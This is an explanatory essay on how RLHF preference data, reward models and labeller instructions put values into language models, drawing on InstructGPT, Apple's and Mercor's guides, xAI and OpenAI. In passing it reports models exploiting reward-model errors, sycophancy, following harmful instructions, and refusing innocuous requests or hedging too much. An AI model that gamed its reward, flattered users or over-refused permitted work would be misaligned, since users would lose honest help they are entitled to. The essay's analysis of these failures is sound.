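# How labeller instructions put values into AI preference data, and why behaviours are hard to trace back to labels

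## How comparisons between answers train a model

Preference data are records of choices between answers. A developer gives a prompt to a language model, collects two answers and asks someone which is better. The developer then uses thousands of these choices to guide the model's training. The people who choose, called labellers (or annotators, raters or tutors), follow labeller instructions, a document of rules, priorities and examples that sets out which answers to prefer. Increasingly, a second model, called an AI judge, makes the choices by following a written prompt or a list of principles.

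Developers use this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the core intuition that people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. However, the values lie in the reason for choosing one answer over another, and the data usually doesn't include that reason.

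### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "Should my city bring in rent control?" Answer A lists the arguments for and against in bullet points and leaves the decision to the reader. Answer B is three sentences long and argues against rent control on the ground that it discourages building.

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a figure of 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. The pretrained model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It might continue the rent question with a newspaper column, a forum quarrel or five more questions about housing. Before any labeller is involved, the model already gives some probability to answers like A and B, and it has already absorbed whatever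 slant the pretraining text had on rent control.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Models now write some of this material too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". After SFT, the model answers the rent question instead of continuing the text. It may also already favour A, if the demonstrators usually wrote balanced answers on political topics. That preference would come from the demonstrations, because no answers have been compared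 yet.

Labellers then compare answers. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of the prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. These pairs are far from independent, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together as separate examples, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass through the data. They therefore kept each prompt's pairs in one batch.

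Labellers often mark their choice on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert notes that the usual practice is to reduce this to a win or loss before training. The winning answer only has to be judged better than the other answer shown, so both may be wrong or evasive.

### From choices to scores

A reward model extends these choices to answers no labeller has seen. Ouyang's team built theirs out of the fine-tuned language model, replacing the final layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number. The training rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

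P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A preferred) is the probability that a labeller picks A over B. The scores of the two answers, given this prompt, are r(A) and r(B). The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula predicts that A wins about 69% of the time, or odds of roughly 2.2 to 1. (The gap is the logarithm of the odds.)

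Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the labeller picked A and 1.17 if they picked B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Adding 5 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats as a known under-specification of this family of models.

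The formula also assumes that each answer has one hidden score, which labellers report with some random error. If 70 of 100 labellers pick answer A over answer B, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.85. The gap is the same whether each labeller had a 70% chance of picking A, or 70 labellers firmly want neutrality on politics and 30 firmly want a straight answer. The second case is a disagreement about values, but it can't be distinguished from noise using the scores alone.

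The meaning of the score is even less clear. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert says this single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labeller's psychology and culture and the on-screen interface. Answer A may have won because it was neutral, which the instructions may have called for, or because it was longer or had bullet points. A single pair cannot separate these causes, and if bulleted answers keep winning across the dataset, the reward model will score answers higher for having bullets. A property that the labels reward but no instruction called for is an unintended feature.

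InstructGPT's reward models predicted human choices moderately well. Their scores matched the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers in the same team 69.6% of the time. All of these labellers came from one small, screened workforce, so the modest drop is not evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

### What reinforcement learning aims at

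In the last stage, the model (now called the policy) answers a new set of prompts that have no human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 of these prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Chasing the score alone goes badly. The policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. A perfect reward model would not fully solve this either: Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would then be to give the single top-scoring answer every time, with all variety gone. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and training tries to maximise

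average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is any possible answer to the prompt, π₀(y) is its probability under the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and π(y) is the probability that training aims to give it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers gives the actual probabilities. This distribution is the optimum because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and this distribution. A divergence is never below zero, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest there.

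The number β controls how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the starting model. When β is large, exp(r(y)/β) is close to 1 for every answer, so the model changes little. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring answer approaches 1, and even a small difference in reward can become a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty on practical grounds, since a reward model is only accurate on answers resembling those it learned from.

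Because the formula multiplies π₀ by a reward term, preference training can preserve a behaviour the model already had. Suppose SFT left the model nine times as likely to give answer A as answer B, and the reward model scores them equally. After ideal training, A is still nine times as likely. An auditor would not find the cause in the preference labels, because the difference comes from π₀.

Actual training runs only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes about the common algorithms, including PPO, which trained InstructGPT, and GRPO, which trained the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. A lean can therefore come from the optimum itself or from the failure to reach it. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish these two kinds of error. The same formula holds whether the reward signal r(y) comes from a reward model, an AI judge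 or a program that checks sums.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the policy formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The probability of each recorded choice then depends only on the model in training and the model it started from. Training can therefore use the preference pairs directly, raising the probability of winners relative to losers, with the most weight on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the older method. Anyone with both models can still compute the reward term β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) for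 a given answer, but there is no standalone reward model to examine separately.

### The three sources of a preference dataset

The discussion so far has taken the pairs of answers as given. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) models the creation of a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities: the probability of the prompt, of the two candidate answers given the prompt, and of the label given the prompt and answers. People set each of these probabilities, either directly or as a by-product of other choices.

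Labels directly cover only the subjects raised in the prompts. If no prompt asks about rent control, the model's behaviour on that subject depends on whatever carries over from other topics. Labellers are also limited to the candidate answers they are shown. If both answers in every political pair are cautiously neutral, labellers cannot reward or punish taking a side, even if the instructions are firm about it. Movva and colleagues call the differences between candidates *measurable* preferences, and those that predict the labels *expressed* preferences.

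A comparison of two datasets of human preference labels shows that labellers given the same instruction can face different choices, depending on how the candidate answers are generated. PRISM and Community Alignment both told labellers to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, and the pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed in content. For example, one might offer practical steps and another advice about mindset, or one might be optimistic and another critical.

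Labeller instructions mainly affect the labels. InstructGPT's labellers also had a little influence on the prompts, since they wrote some of them and were told to skip any whose task was very unclear. But a developer who rewrites the instructions and keeps the old prompts and answers changes only the labels, which are one of the three sources.

### Who makes the labels in 2026

AI developers still pay people to compare answers, usually through outside vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with data delivered weekly and an early calibration period whose data the buyer can expect to largely discard. The buyer and vendor agree on instructions that cover many corner cases and set priorities.

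AI judges took over part of this work early. In its original Constitutional AI method for Claude models, Anthropic replaced human feedback on harmlessness with choices made by a model, based on a written set of principles. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and says Claude itself now uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are preference labels, and the written principles serve as labeller instructions for the model that produces them.

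Rubrics break the judgement into parts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual form, in which the reward is a weighted sum of scores, one per criterion. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a scheme in which one model writes the criteria for each prompt and a judge marks each criterion yes, part or no. For the rent question, the criteria might be "gives the strongest argument on each side" with weight 3 and "answers the question asked" with weight 2. Suppose yes counts as 1, part as a half and no as 0. If A earns yes and part, it scores 4. If B earns no and yes, it scores 2. Swapping the weights would shrink the gap from 2 points to half a point. The criteria and weights show where the value judgement went in, which a bare "A preferred" does not, but they don't show how the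 judge interprets "strongest argument".

*DeepSeek-V4* reports dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself judges answers, using rubric-guided data and only a small set of human annotations. If the policy already favours one side on rent control, that bias may well affect the scores it trains on.

The fourth kind is user ratings, which users give without any instructions. OpenAI described its 2025 pipeline for ChatGPT as a set of weighted reward signals. An update that April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

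In practice, developers mix preference data from different sources. *EnGRICH* (2026), a project on reward models that learn from written critiques, used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 carried human critiques and 48,000 came from a blend of datasets covering general assistance, code, mathematics, safety and creative writing. Pairs from different sources were labelled under different instructions, or none, and a mixture may not record which. Their labels can also favour opposite behaviours, even when humans labelled both datasets. Movva and colleagues found that in Anthropic's early HH-RLHF data, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower, other things being equal. On LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots, answers that refused a request had a win rate 31 points lower.

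Outsiders do not know exactly how the leading commercial models are trained. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data as one item in a general description of more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

Suppose a finished chatbot, asked about rent control in a hundred different ways, nearly always argues against it. The cause could be the pretraining text, the demonstrations, the choice of prompts or candidate answers, a line in the labeller instructions, the labellers' own politics, an AI judge's interpretation of a principle, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or a reward model that scored answers higher for being short. The stages also affect each other, because developers reuse a model's rewarded answers as later training data. According to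 OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this loop helped spread a verbal tic. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited", so it is unclear whether anyone can tell which of these causes produced a given lean.

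## Where values enter labeller instructions

Labeller instructions are the easiest possible cause of such a lean to inspect, because they are written down. But companies seldom publish them in full, and most of the recent ones that outsiders know about were leaked. Identifying the values in them is also harder than it looks. A labeller told to "prefer the less harmful answer" could apply the company's idea of harm, assess what actually harms people, or decide what ought to count as harm.

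### What the labeller is there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. In the extension model, labellers stand in for the designers and judge each case as the designers would if they had the time, so a label the designers disagree with is wrong. In the evidence model, labellers give the designers reason to believe something about the world or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, the labellers' decision counts because they are a fair sample of the public and the designers have agreed to give them a say. It counts even when the designers think it is mistaken.

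Each job needs its own question. Take the two answers about rent control, where A sets out both sides and B argues against it. Following Coyne's scheme, a developer could ask about them in four ways:

| Job | Question to the labeller | Who should label | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer better fits company policy on political topics? | People whose choices match the designers' own | As error |
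| Evidence about facts | Which answer describes the effects of rent control more accurately? | People who know the subject | Usually as error |
| Evidence about opinion | Which answer would most people here find fair? | A representative group, or good judges of local opinion | As part of the finding |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side on rent control? | A random, representative group | By a fair procedure, such as a vote |

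The labellers' job also determines how to read a 70–30 split in favour of A. If they were asked to extend the developer's own policy, the developer can treat the minority as mistaken and may stop hiring them. If they were reporting public opinion, the split is the result, and recording only "A preferred" discards it. If they had the authority to decide, a majority may be enough to settle the matter, although Coyne thinks the choice of voting rule needs its own moral argument.

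If a developer selects labellers who agree with the company, their choices can't carry public authority, because that authority depends on the labellers being independent of the company. A developer that still advertises the result as the public's choice appears to pass on responsibility for any harm while keeping most of the control.

The distinction between evidence and extension partly fits a leaked Apple guide for people who rate a digital assistant's answers. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes the 170-page guide, dated 27 January 2025. Labellers score each answer on six criteria and then compare two answers. Their truthfulness scores are evidence about facts, because they check whether a search or common sources support the claims. Their language scores are evidence about a community, because they judge whether the answer would feel natural where the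 user lives. For example, "soccer" counts against an answer to a British user. Their harmfulness scores are extension, because the standard is Apple's own safety guidelines.

The overall comparison is less clear. Apple advises labellers to ask which response they would rather receive "If YOU were the user who made this user request". The resulting personal preference could be an exercise of authority, although contractors hired to rate answers are not a representative sample of any group, or it could be evidence from a poor sample about what users want. Apple then limits the answer by requiring truthful and safe responses to rank first, which is extension again. All of these judgements end up in one label. Coyne would rather give each quality its own labellers and instructions, but concedes that someone must still decide how much each quality counts.

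InstructGPT is a less clear case of extension than Coyne suggests. Coyne classifies it this way because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But they list those preferences as one of several influences, along with those of the labellers and of the customers who sent in the prompts. Their guide also tells labellers to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, leaving the hardest value judgements to the labellers' own taste.

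Coyne expects vague instructions to produce fragmentation, with some labellers guessing at company policy, some applying their own standards and some trying to speak for the public. Coyne's example is a line from the same guide that tells labellers to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The guide as a whole is less vague, because it goes on to define each word. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their labellers, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made their task clear. This is weak evidence against fragmentation, because labellers could all have found the task clear while interpreting the instructions differently.

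### The definition of harm

In the OpenAI guide that Ouyang and colleagues printed, harm includes physical, psychological and social harm to people, as well as damage to property, the environment and "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing". Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies labellers, mentions only harm to people. An answer explaining the cheapest way to drain a wetland could therefore be harmful under OpenAI's definition and harmless under Mercor's, even if the labellers held the same opinions.

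Apple's list has eight categories of harm, ranging from hate speech and encouragement of suicide to plagiarism and emotional manipulation. The eighth category covers anything to do with Apple's brand, company news, people or products. It protects the company, and a labeller relying on their own moral sense would not have come up with it. Under this category, labellers have to consider an unflattering comparison between an iPhone and a rival's phone as a possible harm, although not every category on the list counts as equally serious.

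Earlier in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI asked labellers to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", without defining "harmful". It dropped this question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Labellers can answer these more consistently, but whoever wrote the list made the value judgement. "Protected class", for example, is a term from discrimination law, so an insult to a group that the law doesn't protect may not count.

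### Which criterion wins

Most guides ask for answers that are helpful, true and safe, but they differ on what labellers should do when no answer is all three. Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in a month. One answer gives a crash diet that would probably work, while the other explains the danger and suggests a slower plan.

Suppose a labeller is comparing two weight-loss answers, a crash diet that seems more helpful and a slower plan that is safer. Under Mercor's sample instructions, labellers rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", which favours the crash diet. Under Apple's instructions, safety overrides helpfulness, so labellers should prefer the slower plan. Mercor does ask labellers to explain any trade-off in writing, so a later reader could see why a labeller chose the crash diet.

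For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced preference labels for training. In the final evaluations, it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". The instructions differed because training a model to refuse requests raised design questions that the team left for later, including the risk that the model would start refusing innocuous ones.

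Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow the user's instruction, even when this could cause harm. When asked to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first. But the team didn't train a second model on labels with the opposite priority, and InstructGPT might behave this way just because it is better at following instructions.

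The InstructGPT paper prints the labeller guide for final evaluations. An auditor who mistook it for the training guide would get the model's priorities backwards.

The evaluation guide allowed exceptions to its ranking. A less safe or less truthful answer could still be preferred if it was "much more helpful", only "slightly" worse on the other criteria, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Labellers had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant. Apple instead built one such decision into its labelling software, which rejects the top satisfaction rating for any answer marked as even slightly harmful.

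Labellers can also decline to choose. OpenAI's labelling interface encouraged them to mark answers of similar quality as ties, and the team dropped ties before training the reward model. If a labeller couldn't decide between a helpful answer and a safe one, the reward model wasn't trained on that comparison.

### Lists of sensitive topics

Listing a topic as sensitive means that labellers should treat it with more care than other topics. Choosing which topics to list therefore requires a judgement about which questions are settled, even if the instructions don't specify which view is right.

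The reported changes to Apple's instructions in March 2025 concern such a list. Politico compared the new guide with one used from 2024 to early 2025. Both were for labellers at Transperfect, a subcontractor with about 200 people doing this work in Barcelona. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Politico found that Apple had added vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan and policies on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to its sensitive topics. Gun control and LGBTQ+ rights were already on the list. Politico also found that Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism".

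MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) quotes the old definition, in which intolerance was "characterized by a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". Under that wording, a labeller could mark an answer as harmful for being sceptical of diversity programmes. The new guide still treats discrimination as harmful but lists DEI as controversial, so an answer that only praises such programmes may now need more context.

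Apple told Politico that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false". Transperfect also denied the claims and said that none of the more than 70 updates it had received over the past year had changed any policy. 9to5Mac points out that Apple did not deny the specific edits. AppleInsider interprets the edits as routine updates to keep up with current controversies, and warns that anonymous sources often have ulterior motives.

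Both accounts could be true. Apple bases its denial on its Responsible AI principles, one of which, as reproduced by Dataconomy, commits the company to avoiding "stereotypes and systemic biases". Both versions of the guide fit a principle that broad, so labellers' choices can change while the policy stays the same. It is also unclear whether the labels were used for training, since Apple describes the vendors' work as evaluating its models. Without labels from before and after the change to the guide, the effect of that change on Apple's models is unknown.

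According to AppleInsider, contractors should look for more consideration, context and evidence in answers on controversial topics. This seems reasonable for Kashmir, but for vaccines it could lead labellers to prefer an answer that repeats weak objections over one that plainly states what the evidence shows, depending on how they understood "context".

Coyne would leave many of these decisions to a representative group of the public, and gives the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that refusing to say raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This is a hard case for the proposal, because the group might vote to have the chatbot withhold a settled fact.

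An instruction can also name an ideology to watch for. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, told its tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". PolitiFact likewise describes programmers under Elon Musk's direction working to remove both from Grok's replies. Both are complaints the political right makes about the left. Tutors who follow such an instruction conscientiously will catch left-wing slant more often than right-wing slant, unless the instructions also cover right-wing slant.

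The onboarding documents also had rules that look neutral. Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. For the rent control question, the first rule favours answer A, which leaves the decision to the reader. The second favours A only if both sides have merit, which the tutor has to judge.

### Worked examples

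Labellers can pick up a preference from the pattern in researchers' example choices, even if the researchers couldn't have described it. Coyne notes that Ziegler and colleagues, whose 2019 method InstructGPT followed, gave labellers about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made.

InstructGPT's evaluation guide gave labellers the example question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", which has a false premise. According to the guide, a good output refutes the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is a bad output. Labellers might not infer from the word "truthful" alone that a cautious non-answer can mislead, and the example makes this explicit.

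According to MobileSyrup, both the old and new versions of Apple's guide included an example in which a user asks why Donald Trump's supporters are "so radical". The old version called the question potentially "an example of discrimination based on political affiliation". The new one tells labellers to scrutinise the word "radical", because it may seem inflammatory and because applying it to an entire group can be stereotyping.

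It isn't obvious which version is stricter. Apple classes discrimination as a harm and "inflammatory" sounds milder, but the new text requires closer attention. Both versions treat the user's wording as the problem, so labellers following either would probably mark down an answer that accepts the premise. The quoted passages don't make clear whether the best answer would refuse, challenge the word or discuss research on political extremism. The new version gives its reason in general terms, which should help a labeller who later sees the same question about socialists.

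### Gaps and vague words

Where the instructions give no rule, labellers have to supply one. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that after RLHF its models could still give advice on committing crimes, and could also refuse innocuous requests or hedge too much. It wrote that such behaviours "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified" during the collection of data for the reward model. The people who made this diagnosis knew the instructions and had seen the results, but the report includes no experiment comparing models trained on labels from more and less specific instructions. OpenAI also didn't say that the gaps caused any particular behaviour.

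In one of the report's examples, an early version of GPT-4 was asked where to find cheap cigarettes and declined to help anyone obtain "illegal or harmful products". A later version suggested discount shops and duty-free stores, with a health warning. Cigarettes are legal but they kill people, so a labeller told only to prefer harmless answers could defend either response.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding a reward signal from GPT-4 itself. The model used a rubric written by people to classify each answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. The company had made other improvements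 too, so the figures don't show how much the rubric contributed.

On InstructGPT's labelling form, labellers recorded whether each output expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but the printed guide has no rule on whether either is a fault. Answer B on rent control expresses an opinion, so a labeller who wants a customer assistant to be neutral would mark it down, while one who wants a straight answer might prefer it.

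A vague word can leave as much to the labeller's judgement as a missing rule. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked guides for contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers to real users. Under one guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. If a user who has just lost their job shares a poor business plan, the labeller must decide how much sympathy is appropriate and when it becomes flattery. Hundreds of contractors make such decisions, and they may not all agree.

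Coyne thinks tone is mostly up to the company, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. That would make this a case of extension. But labellers can only extend a preference they know, and they can't tell from "appropriately" what OpenAI prefers.

### Detailed rules or loose ones

Anthropic collected its early preference data with deliberately loose instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues say they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Because they were testing a training method, they saw no need to define the words. They chose workers mainly for sophisticated and varied conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. According to Coyne, they hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as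 a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

This approach is reasonable because it didn't impose the researchers' own definition of harm, and it let labellers respond to situations that no rule-writer had foreseen. Workers also compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, so nobody had to weigh the two in a single label. But anyone training one model on both kinds of data still has to decide how much of each to use. That decision in effect sets the priority between helpfulness and harmlessness, and it doesn't appear in the labeller instructions.

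The main drawback is that the standard becomes the crowdworkers' own ideas of harm, which depend on whom the company happened to hire. An auditor who finds a strange pattern in the labels also has no rule to compare it with. The two objectives have since spread beyond that experiment. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, describes them as part of the training of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2, and calls for approaches more sensitive to context.

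OpenAI argues for detail in its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* describes the first version as high-level guidelines for human labellers. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says its overall goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict. For example, when a user wants help harming someone, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and naming both goals doesn't settle which comes first.

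Detailed principles have a further advantage when the judge is an AI. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, gives greater transparency as one motive. Another is speed, because developers can change the objective without collecting new human labels. Coyne adds that specific principles encode the designers' preferences, whereas "avoid harmfulness" encodes hardly any. The AI judge still draws on its pretraining text to interpret the principles.

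A detailed rule can also be wrong, and the mistake may affect a large share of the labels. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know. The finished model sometimes said that a simple question had no single answer, even when it had a fairly clear one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had picked this up, but they didn't test this by removing the instruction. If they are right, excessive hedging can come from an explicit rule as well as from missing rules, which OpenAI later blamed in GPT-4's case.

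The right amount of detail in labeller instructions seems to depend on what the labels are for. If labellers are meant to apply the designers' policy, they need detailed instructions because they can't otherwise know what the designers want. If the labels are meant to measure public opinion, detailed rules on what to find offensive would distort the result, and the designers should focus on choosing a representative group of labellers. If a company gives loose instructions to whoever is available, the labels represent neither its own policy nor public opinion.

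There is little direct evidence on how much the wording of instructions changes the labels. Small changes to a survey question can shift people's answers, so instruction wording probably has a similar effect on labellers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the model's behaviour. In 2026, Coyne still listed the effect of instructions on labellers as an open question.

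## How labellers turn instructions into choices

A rule's wording is only one of the things that affect a label. A company first picks and trains its labellers. They then read the rule, settle whatever it leaves open and often pass their work to a reviewer. The label is shaped mostly by the instruction at some of these steps and by the labeller's own values at others.

### Hiring and screening

A company can get its values into the labels by hiring people who already share them. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by giving candidates a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues favoured those who ranked answers and flagged sensitive content as the researchers had, aiming for about 75% agreement on each. Labellers picked this way will often make the choice the designers wanted even where the guide has no rule.

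The test did not visibly increase agreement among labellers. The screened labellers chose the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group from the same vendors that skipped the test. Both groups disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons, whereas choosing at random between two answers would produce disagreement on half. Screening may have brought the labels closer to the researchers' views, but agreement among labellers doesn't measure that.

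Anthropic's early crowdworkers faced no such test, and according to Coyne the company banned only a small number of them, for very poor work.

Commercial screening can focus on things other than a labeller's judgement. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer with the pseudonym Katya who found work through Mercor. An AI interviewer asked about her CV, and she then had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The article doesn't mention any test of how she would judge an answer. On her first project, managers called the customer only "the client". A labeller who doesn't know whose model it is can't use that company's public statements to fill a gap in the guide.

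The job market also affects who becomes a labeller. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a graduate who spent four to five months looking for entry-level media work before joining xAI as a trainer for Grok. If many labellers come to the work this way, their shared background may affect the labels, even though no one chose them for it.

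### Training and worked examples

Katya's onboarding session for her second contract took place on Zoom on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. Her job was to judge how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable in real conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English.

Inadequate training and time pressure seem to be common. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found that 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The respondents did many kinds of data work, and the survey recorded their opinions, not their error rates. But a labeller who has half-learned a long guide and has little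 time will probably go by instinct, so poor training shifts the decision towards the labeller's own values.

The company may not find out when its instructions confuse labellers. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which outside annotators learned from video tutorials and never sent back comments on them. The team improved the videos and guidelines using feedback from its in-house annotators. Those changes fixed what confused the in-house group, but something else may have confused the outside annotators.

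When people do learn from instructions, they learn a lot from the examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language models. Crowdworkers had written the datasets' items after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples. That pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the crowdworkers' items. In a dataset about the duration of events, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, the workers amplified the pattern. About 36% of the examples asked for a name, but nearly 60% of the workers' questions did.

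The instructions caused at least part of the similarity between the questions. Parmar and colleagues compared what workers wrote for two of the datasets with and without examples in the instructions, and the dominant pattern was substantially less frequent without them. The task itself may also invite that kind of question.

These workers were writing text, so the finding is about data closer to demonstrations than to preference labels. Someone comparing two answers has no phrase to copy. They could still pick up a pattern from the sample verdicts, such as the longer answer usually winning, but Parmar and colleagues did not test this.

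### Reading the rule

A direct way to test how a rule's wording affects ratings is to reword the rule and keep the responses fixed. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) did this with both people and AI judges. One version of an instruction asked "Is the response understandable?" and another asked whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". Ten professional freelancers rated 650 items under such variants, with at least three people rating each item. No one saw the same item twice in a row under different wordings.

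Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The freelancers reached 0.80 across wordings and datasets on the version of kappa for groups. An earlier study that the team cites found that paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72. Rewording therefore affects how people label, but not very much, and on a narrow question like this the instruction is likely to decide the label.

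This test used paraphrased instructions, and the labels were scores and yes-or-no answers rather than choices between two answers. Changing what the instructions mean, such as by putting safety above helpfulness, should change the labels more.

### Filling the gaps

Labellers have much more freedom when the rules conflict or don't cover the case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One labeller puts accuracy first and prefers an answer that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes. Another wants to reduce the user's anxiety and prefers an answer that suggests relaxing and getting enough sleep. Both labellers are following principles that the company would endorse.

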